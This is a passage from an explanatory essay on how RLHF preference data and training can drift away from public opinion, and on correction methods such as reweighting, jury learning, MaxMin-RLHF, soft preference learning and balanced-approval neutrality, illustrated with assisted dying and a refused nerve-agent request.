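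A researcher studying drift could add a feature for taking the patient's side on assisted dying. Its imprint would show whether the reward model favours that side, but not whether the model favours it more than the annotators did. To test that, the researcher would fit a similar equation to the annotators' choices and compare the two equations. The labels are another weak point. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them, and they warn of circularity when language models assess other models' values.

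Their second measure is alignment resistance:

resistance = pairs where r(rejected answer) > r(chosen answer) / all pairs

The model that hadn't seen the comparisons disagreed with the annotator on 43% of pairs, compared with 26% for the model that had seen them. On 8% of pairs, though, the first model agreed with the annotator and the second didn't.

A resistance rate of 26% may be less serious than it sounds. If opinion split 70–30 on every pair and one annotator judged each, a reward model that always ranked the majority's answer first would "resist" 30% of the time. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowd workers in the same project. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. Where it preferred one, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of those where neither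 did. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous or noisy comparisons explain part of the resistance.

Resistance is better evidence of drift when it mostly affects annotators on one side. If the reward model's scores contradict 25% of the annotators who chose A and 25% of those who chose B, the model may just be inaccurate. If they contradict 5% of the first group and 60% of the second, the scores favour A more than the annotators' choices did.

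### A study that separates the four sources

Selection, social influence, pooling and optimisation can all push an assistant towards answer A. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by testing only the finished assistant, but they could do so in a single study by keeping records at every stage.

The researchers would draw a random sample of the reference population and also advertise for annotators as a developer normally does. Everyone in both groups would privately judge the same pairs of answers, and the applicants would do so before taking any qualification test. All the applicants, including those who later failed the test, would form an unscreened comparison panel. The gap between the random sample and this panel is the effect of recruitment, and the gap between the panel and the applicants who passed is the effect of the test.

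Annotators should see some pairs twice, because a test can change the results without selecting for opinion. A test that removed only people who click at random would widen A's lead. Repeated pairs would reveal this, since such people often contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues list other checks that designers can build into a dataset. Asking the same question in different words can expose preferences that people construct on the spot, and randomising the order of answers can expose people who choose without much thought. Asking several questions about the same concept can show whether annotators understand it differently.

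Next, the researchers would randomly split the annotators who passed into two sets. One set would discuss some of the pairs in groups, and the other would spend the same time on those pairs alone. Everyone would then judge the pairs again in private. The effect of social influence is the change in the discussion groups minus the change among those who worked alone. To test for group polarisation in particular, the researchers should make some of the groups like-minded and others mixed.

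The number of groups matters more than the number of people, because members of a group influence one another. If group averages typically change by about a point in either direction (a standard deviation of 1), a study needs about 16 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 1.03. With 16 groups of four in each condition, Souma and colleagues found no significant difference in opinion change between groups told to refute opposing views and groups told to weigh both sides, but a study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

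In the last stage, the researchers would train a reward model and then an assistant on each group's judgements, keeping the starting model, pairs of answers, number of judgements and settings the same across groups. They could identify the effect of pooling by comparing a reward model's predicted split with the annotators' actual split, and the effect of optimisation by comparing the assistant's answers with the reward model's prediction. They should also divide one group's judgements randomly in half and train on each half, to see how much two models can differ by chance.

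The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Stage | Share for A | Odds multiplied by | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the public | 60% | – | Reference point |
| Annotators who passed, first answers | 70% | 1.56 | Selection |
| Same annotators, second answers after working alone | 71% | 1.05 | Answering twice |
| Same annotators, second answers after discussion | 80% | 1.63 | Social influence |
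| Reward model's prediction | 84% | 1.31 | Pooling |
| Trained assistant | 99% | 18.9 | Optimisation |

The multiplier in the discussion row is relative to the annotators who worked alone, and each of the other multipliers is relative to the row above. Odds are a fairer measure than percentage points here, because a share already at 84% can rise by at most 16 points.

Matched models also show how much drift would remain if the developer fixed only the earlier stages. Suppose pooling again multiplied the odds of answer A by 1.31, and optimisation again raised them to the power of about 2.8. An assistant trained on the random sample's own answers would then give answer A about 87% of the time. About 27 of the 39 points between the original assistant and the public would remain, even if the annotators were representative and never spoke to one another.

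## How can drift be corrected?

Pooling and optimisation caused 27 of the 39 points of drift in the last example, so those 27 would have remained even if the developer had recruited representative annotators and kept them apart. Correcting drift therefore means changing the training as well as the recruitment. But training can't recover opinions that nobody collected, so the first corrections come before it starts.

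### Before training

Stratified recruitment reserves places for each group in proportion to its share of the population. If people over 65 make up a fifth of adults, they get 20 places out of 100. These places should be filled with people who have passed any qualification test, because testing them afterwards could leave some places empty. Quotas balance only the traits the developer thought to list. If a test removes supporters of answer B at every age, the pool could have a perfect mix of ages and still split 75–25 on assisted dying.

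If annotators are going to discuss their work, they should each record a private answer first. The developer can then compare each person's answers before and after the discussion and decide which to use. If the annotators discussed what Oregon's law says, the second answers are probably better. If they discussed whether the law is just, and support for A rose from 70% to 80%, the first answers are a safer record of what they thought independently. Answering twice does take everyone more time. Developers should also mix the groups, since studies of mixed groups found polarisation less often than studies of like-minded ones, but they can do this only if the pool contains people who disagree.

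### Weights of 0.8 and 1.6

Reweighting corrects an unbalanced pool after the annotators have finished. Everyone in a group gets the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 60% of the public. Giving A's supporters a weight of 0.8 (60/75) and B's supporters a weight of 1.6 (40/25) makes the weighted split 60–40, matching the public's. Training then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the annotator's weight.

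Weighting makes the data slightly less informative, because the results depend more on fewer people. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, 100 annotators with these weights provide about as much information as 89 unweighted ones.

The example is somewhat unrealistic, because a developer who already knew that 60% of the public preferred A wouldn't need annotators to find out. In practice, developers base weights on traits whose shares of the public are known from official statistics or surveys, such as age and education, and have to hope that balancing those traits will also balance opinions.

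Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting in a simulation. They took 3,000 tweets that many people had labelled and invented two equally common types of annotator, one stricter than average about offensive language and one more lenient. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on labels from a balanced pool, from pools with too few strict annotators, and from an unbalanced pool in which they had duplicated every strict annotator's labels, which has the same effect as doubling the weight of those labels.

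Duplication made the model's predicted probabilities about as accurate as a balanced pool did, without any new labels. The unbalanced pools hardly affected the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no labels, so a developer who checked only the labels could have missed the problem. Duplication didn't help overall with hate speech, which annotators reported in only 17% of cases, though there were signs that it helped on tweets that divided annotators fairly evenly.

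In this simulation, the strict annotators who remained were always a fair sample of strict annotators in general. This may not be true of real pools. If a qualification test removed B's supporters at every level of education, graduates and non-graduates in the pool might both split 75–25, and weighting by education could not change the total. Weighting by politics would fail in the same way if the only conservatives who passed were those who agreed with the researchers.

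Reweighting also works poorly when a group has very few annotators. If two of 100 annotators come from a group that makes up 20% of the public, each of them gets a weight of 10, so one careless click from either counts about twelve times as much as a click from anyone else. The uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size to about 38 annotators. Reweighting can't correct for a group that has no annotators.

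Ghafouri and colleagues propose a different kind of weight, based on how consistently people answer. They also suggest giving less weight to items on which annotators disagree. That could backfire on value questions. If a pair of answers about assisted dying split annotators 60–40, the reward model would learn less from it and more from annotators' judgments on other subjects.

### Juries, spreads and margins

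The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on every rating instead of a majority vote. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, this affected toxicity more than replacing men's ratings with women's did. Other methods change what the reward model learns.

Jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, lets a developer decide whose judgement should count. It has four steps:

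1. People from different groups label a dataset, and the developer records who gave which label.
2. The developer allocates the seats on an imaginary jury. For questions about assisted dying, two seats out of ten might go to disabled people.
3. A model that has learned to predict each annotator's answers fills the seats at random from the right groups and predicts each juror's decision. It does this many times.
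4. The system averages the decisions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

The jurors never meet, so they can't polarise. But the model needs enough labels from each person to predict their answers, and the method can't add annotators to a small group. If the dataset has only three disabled annotators, every jury will draw its two disabled jurors from those three.

Distributional reward models estimate how widely people's scores for an answer would vary, as well as the average. Suppose 60% of annotators would score a one-sided answer 8 and the rest would score it −2, while everyone would score a balanced answer 3. The one-sided answer has the higher average, 4 compared with 3. A cautious developer could instead compare the highest score that at least 80% of annotators would match or exceed for each answer, which is 3 for the balanced answer and −2 for the one-sided one.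 Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend this kind of risk-averse training when annotators may be applying different standards without the developer's knowledge.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored answers similarly whether annotators agreed or disagreed, but the distributional models could identify the answers that divided them. Both datasets have several annotators per pair, unlike most preference data. Careless clicking can also produce a wide spread of scores, so a developer who trains a model to avoid answers with a wide spread may also make it avoid answers that were merely confusing.

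Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, add a margin to the usual training formula. If n people judge a pair and k of them prefer the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 vote gives 0.2 and a tie gives 0. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m), where m is the margin, so a larger margin pushes the two responses' scores further apart. With a margin of 0, this is the ordinary formula, so the method increases the separation for pairs that annotators agree on without bringing the scores of contested pairs closer together.

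Collecting ten real votes on every pair would be expensive, so the researchers had a language model, Llama-3 70B, judge each pair ten times. They trained a small reward model with the resulting margins and tested it on 150 pairs, for which three people had estimated how many out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but that result comes from just 25 pairs.

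Ten answers from one model aren't the opinions of ten people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic votes may misrepresent some groups. If Llama chose the neutral answer about assisted dying all ten times, the margin would be 1, and the reward model would learn to treat a contested pair as settled.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the assistant for whichever group of annotators it currently serves worst. They first prove what they call an impossibility result. An assistant trained on everyone's pooled preferences serves each group worse than one trained for that group alone, by at least a certain amount. This minimum loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks.

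The theorem is a weaker criticism of ordinary RLHF than it sounds, because no single assistant, however a company trains it, can always give supporters of A and supporters of B their favourite answer to the same question. It is a good reason to measure each group's loss separately, but it doesn't show that the worst-off group should get priority.

The method finds the groups from people's choices, so it doesn't need demographic data. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The software assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on the choices of its own annotators. It repeats both steps until the groups settle. Training the assistant then means solving

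max over π of [ min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. In practice, the software repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the assistant to raise it.

In a small test with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

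The next table shows how often the trained assistants beat the original Tulu2-7B, according to GPT-4. Each cell gives the figures for the first and second groups. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

| Preferences tested | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Set 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
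| Set 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The researchers appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the last column, which makes the method look very good. In the middle column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The test had 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 or 3 points amounts to one or two of them. Much of the minority's disadvantage might disappear if the developer simply reweighted the groups.

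The GPT-2 groups also wanted compatible things, since a review can be both positive and short. On assisted dying, an answer that satisfies one group may dissatisfy the other. If supporters of A and B care equally, MaxMin-RLHF would give each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60–40 or 99–1.

It is also difficult to decide which group is worst off, because adding ten points to all of one group's scores changes none of the reward model's predictions but could change which group has the lowest score. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid this problem by measuring each person's gain or loss compared with the assistant choosing between the two answers at random. They show that, if people's preferences are weighted sums of an answer's features, a developer can maximise the average benefit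 while capping the loss to any person or group.

In the assisted-dying example, a person's benefit can be measured as the share of replies that give their preferred answer, minus one half. If the assistant always gives A, each of A's supporters gains 0.5 and each of B's supporters loses 0.5. With losses capped at 0.2, the assistant would give A 70% of the time. With no losses allowed, it would give each answer half the time, as it would under MaxMin-RLHF. By adjusting the cap, a developer can choose any point between always giving the majority's preferred answer and treating the two groups equally, but the mathematics doesn't determine which point is fair.

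Protecting the worst-off also takes richer data than most projects collect. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. They also describe a method that trains a small set of reward models, without identifying groups, so that the models' combined choices match the observed split. With five models, three might score A higher and two might score B higher.

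### Undoing the amplification

A perfectly balanced reward model can still produce a lopsided assistant. With a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer, training at β = 0.1 turns a 60–40 split into 98–2. Soft preference learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate strengths:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

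H(π), the entropy, is larger when the assistant's answers are more varied. H(π, π₀), the cross-entropy, is larger when the starting model would have been unlikely to write those answers. Ordinary RLHF is the special case in which α equals β. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

If the starting model is uniform, the first factor is the same for both answers, so the assistant's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/α. A 60–40 split among annotators gives odds of 1.5, so the assistant's odds are 1.5 when α = 1 and 1.5² = 2.25 when α = 0.5.

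| Training | Gives A after a 60–40 split | Gives A after a 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.998% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | 60% | 75% |

Soft preference learning can't correct a skewed annotator pool, as the last column shows. To get from 75–25 back to the public's 60–40, a developer needs both the weights and α = 1.

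The separate strengths also help when the starting model strongly favours one answer. In the earlier example, the model was 99 times as likely to give A as B, although 75% of annotators preferred B. Ordinary RLHF gave A either far too often or almost never. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, soft preference learning gives A about 35% of the time, fairly close to the 25% of annotators who prefer it.

The method still inherits any mistakes in the reward model. When annotators also compared answer C, a badly written version of B, the Bradley-Terry scores put B first even though 60 of the 100 annotators preferred A. At α = 1, the assistant would then give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%.

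Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO version kept using the same name. Raising the temperature, which makes each word choice more random, added variety but also produced strings of nonsense. Soft preference learning added similar variety with much less damage when α was twice β. At that ratio, the method is still far from proportional representation, since it would turn a 60–40 split into 88–12 if β were 0.1.

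In experiments, settings between ordinary RLHF and α = 1 worked best, and pushing variety too far lowered quality, perhaps because a little amplification filters out noise in the data.

Preference matching, from Xiao and colleagues, aims directly for proportional representation. They worked out which penalty would make the assistant's probabilities match the reward model's predictions exactly, and found that it is essentially the entropy term alone (α = 1 and β = 0 in the formula above). Because an assistant can also produce variety by writing gibberish, the version they tested considers only responses that resemble natural language.

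They measured success by the KL divergence between the assistant and the reward model, which would be zero for a perfect match. Preference matching reduced it by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68), but neither model came close to a perfect match. The measure compares the assistant with the reward model rather than with people, so it would miss any bias the reward model had learned.

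By contrast, the result that Liu and colleagues proved implies that Nash learning with almost no KL penalty would turn a 60–40 split into 100–0. The best argument for Nash learning is its guarantee about average benefit. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that compares the average benefit from an assistant with the highest average possible, in the worst case consistent with the annotators' comparisons. The result depends on η, which is larger when annotators more reliably choose the answer they like better. For large η, the best possible assistant could be up to about η/2 times as beneficial as one trained by Nash learning. In the worst case, it would be at least η times as beneficial as one trained by RLHF with no KL penalty. No method that uses only one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee more than Nash learning does. However, Nash learning requires training a model to compete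 against versions of itself, and it needs a preference model that compares answers in pairs.

The largest language models these researchers retrained had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to the much larger assistants that companies sell.

### Five aims

Researchers can agree on this mathematics and still disagree about what an assistant should do. The table applies five possible aims to two cases, using invented percentages. In the first, 60% of annotators prefer a neutral answer about assisted dying (A) and 40% a one-sided answer (B). In the second, a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and 95% of annotators prefer a refusal and 5% instructions. In each case, both sides care equally.

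| Aim | Assisted dying | Nerve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A every time | Refusal every time |
| Represent views in proportion | A 60% of the time | Instructions 5% of the time |
| Protect the worst-off group | A 50% of the time | Instructions 50% of the time |
| Present several views | Arguments from both sides every time | Instructions, next to reasons for withholding them |
| Seek equal approval | Whichever answer both sides approve of about equally | Possibly partial instructions |

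Following the majority works well on assisted dying only because the majority happens to prefer a neutral answer. If 60% had preferred answer B, the model would tell every user that a dying adult's own choice should settle the matter.

Proportional representation would keep B among the assistant's answers. Unlike the Borda count, it also discourages annotators from misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that annotators have no reason to misreport if the assistant follows the wishes of one annotator picked at random, which in this case gives a 60–40 split. But an individual user may still get a one-sided answer by chance.

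Protecting the worst-off group is most appealing when the same people would otherwise lose every vote, as disabled opponents of assisted dying might. It is hard to defend when the group is tiny and there are few good reasons for its view, because a group gets the same protection whatever its size.

A model can present several views in each answer, so that the view a user sees doesn't depend on chance. Anthropic's version of this aim is "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) describes as an effort to have Claude treat competing viewpoints with equal depth. The developer still has to decide which views to include. Adding more views makes an answer longer and harder to read, and some readers will object to seeing the other side at all.

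### Equal approval from opposing sides

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes testing answers on the people who disagree. Stray calls an answer neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray names this standard "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

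Stray argues that an assistant can change people's minds and still be neutral. Sometimes people should change their minds, and a company that trained an assistant to have no effect on voting intentions might get one that hid good arguments from users so they wouldn't change their vote.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a procedure. The procedure first discards any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. It then selects, from the rest, the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

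They tested it on 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, including abortion and gun control. The questions came from real Reddit posts, some of them angry. For each question, they collected the default answers of five AI models and had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph from each. Every participant rated four answers on different issues. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means people agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

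| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. People liked it only slightly less than an answer that took their own side. Grok's default answers treated the two sides almost equally, but on 95% of issues another answer pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less, which shows why the first step of the procedure matters.

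These results suggest that the aims conflict less than the assisted-dying example implies. On the averages in the table, a one-sided answer would earn more total approval than the balanced one only if more than about 78% of users shared its view. Ordinary preference data could still favour the one-sided answer. If 60 annotators slightly prefer it to the balanced answer and 40 intensely dislike it, it wins 60–40, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly annotators feel. Offering annotators a balanced answer and asking them to rate each answer separately might therefore correct more drift than a more sophisticated training method.

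Balanced answers were less well received on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin". The study measured approval, not accuracy, and a reader can approve of an answer that flatters both sides with bad arguments.

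Insisting on equal scores can be wasteful too. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 with supporters of legal assisted dying and 0.67 with opponents, and another scores 0.68 with both. Under the rule, the second answer is chosen, which lowers the score among supporters by 0.22 and raises it among opponents by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues accept that some people may prefer other kinds of balance, such as approval in proportion to each side's size. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible and offers eight techniques for approximating it.

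### The nerve agent

Several aims that look fair on assisted dying are dangerous when a user asks for a weapon. An assistant that represented annotators in proportion would give instructions for a nerve agent in one reply out of 20, so someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting them. Protecting the worst-off group would be even worse. Most of the people the weapon might kill aren't annotators, so their loss isn't counted in any group's score.

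The equal approval rule could also favour a partial recipe over a refusal. A refusal might please nearly everyone who wanted one and almost nobody who wanted instructions, while a partial recipe might leave both sides moderately dissatisfied. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their definition to controversial questions about values.

Amplification is useful here, although it causes trouble on political questions. By the same formula, a model trained at β = 0.1 on the 95–5 preference for refusing would give the instructions in about one reply in six trillion. The formula ignores the mistakes that a real reward model makes, but training should still make such replies rarer. Risk-averse training also helps, because it can reject an answer that only a minority of annotators consider very harmful. On assisted dying, the same caution could let a minority veto any answer that it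 strongly disliked.

A developer therefore needs different rules for different requests. For dangerous requests, Coyne's first account of annotators seems best, in which they apply a standard that the company has set and takes responsibility for. For political ones, the company could require a balanced answer and use annotators from opposing sides to check that it is fair. But somebody has to sort the requests, and annotators won't always agree on that either. If a user asks which drugs Oregon's doctors prescribe for assisted dying, and at what dose, some annotators will see a factual question about a legal medical practice and others a request for help with suicide.
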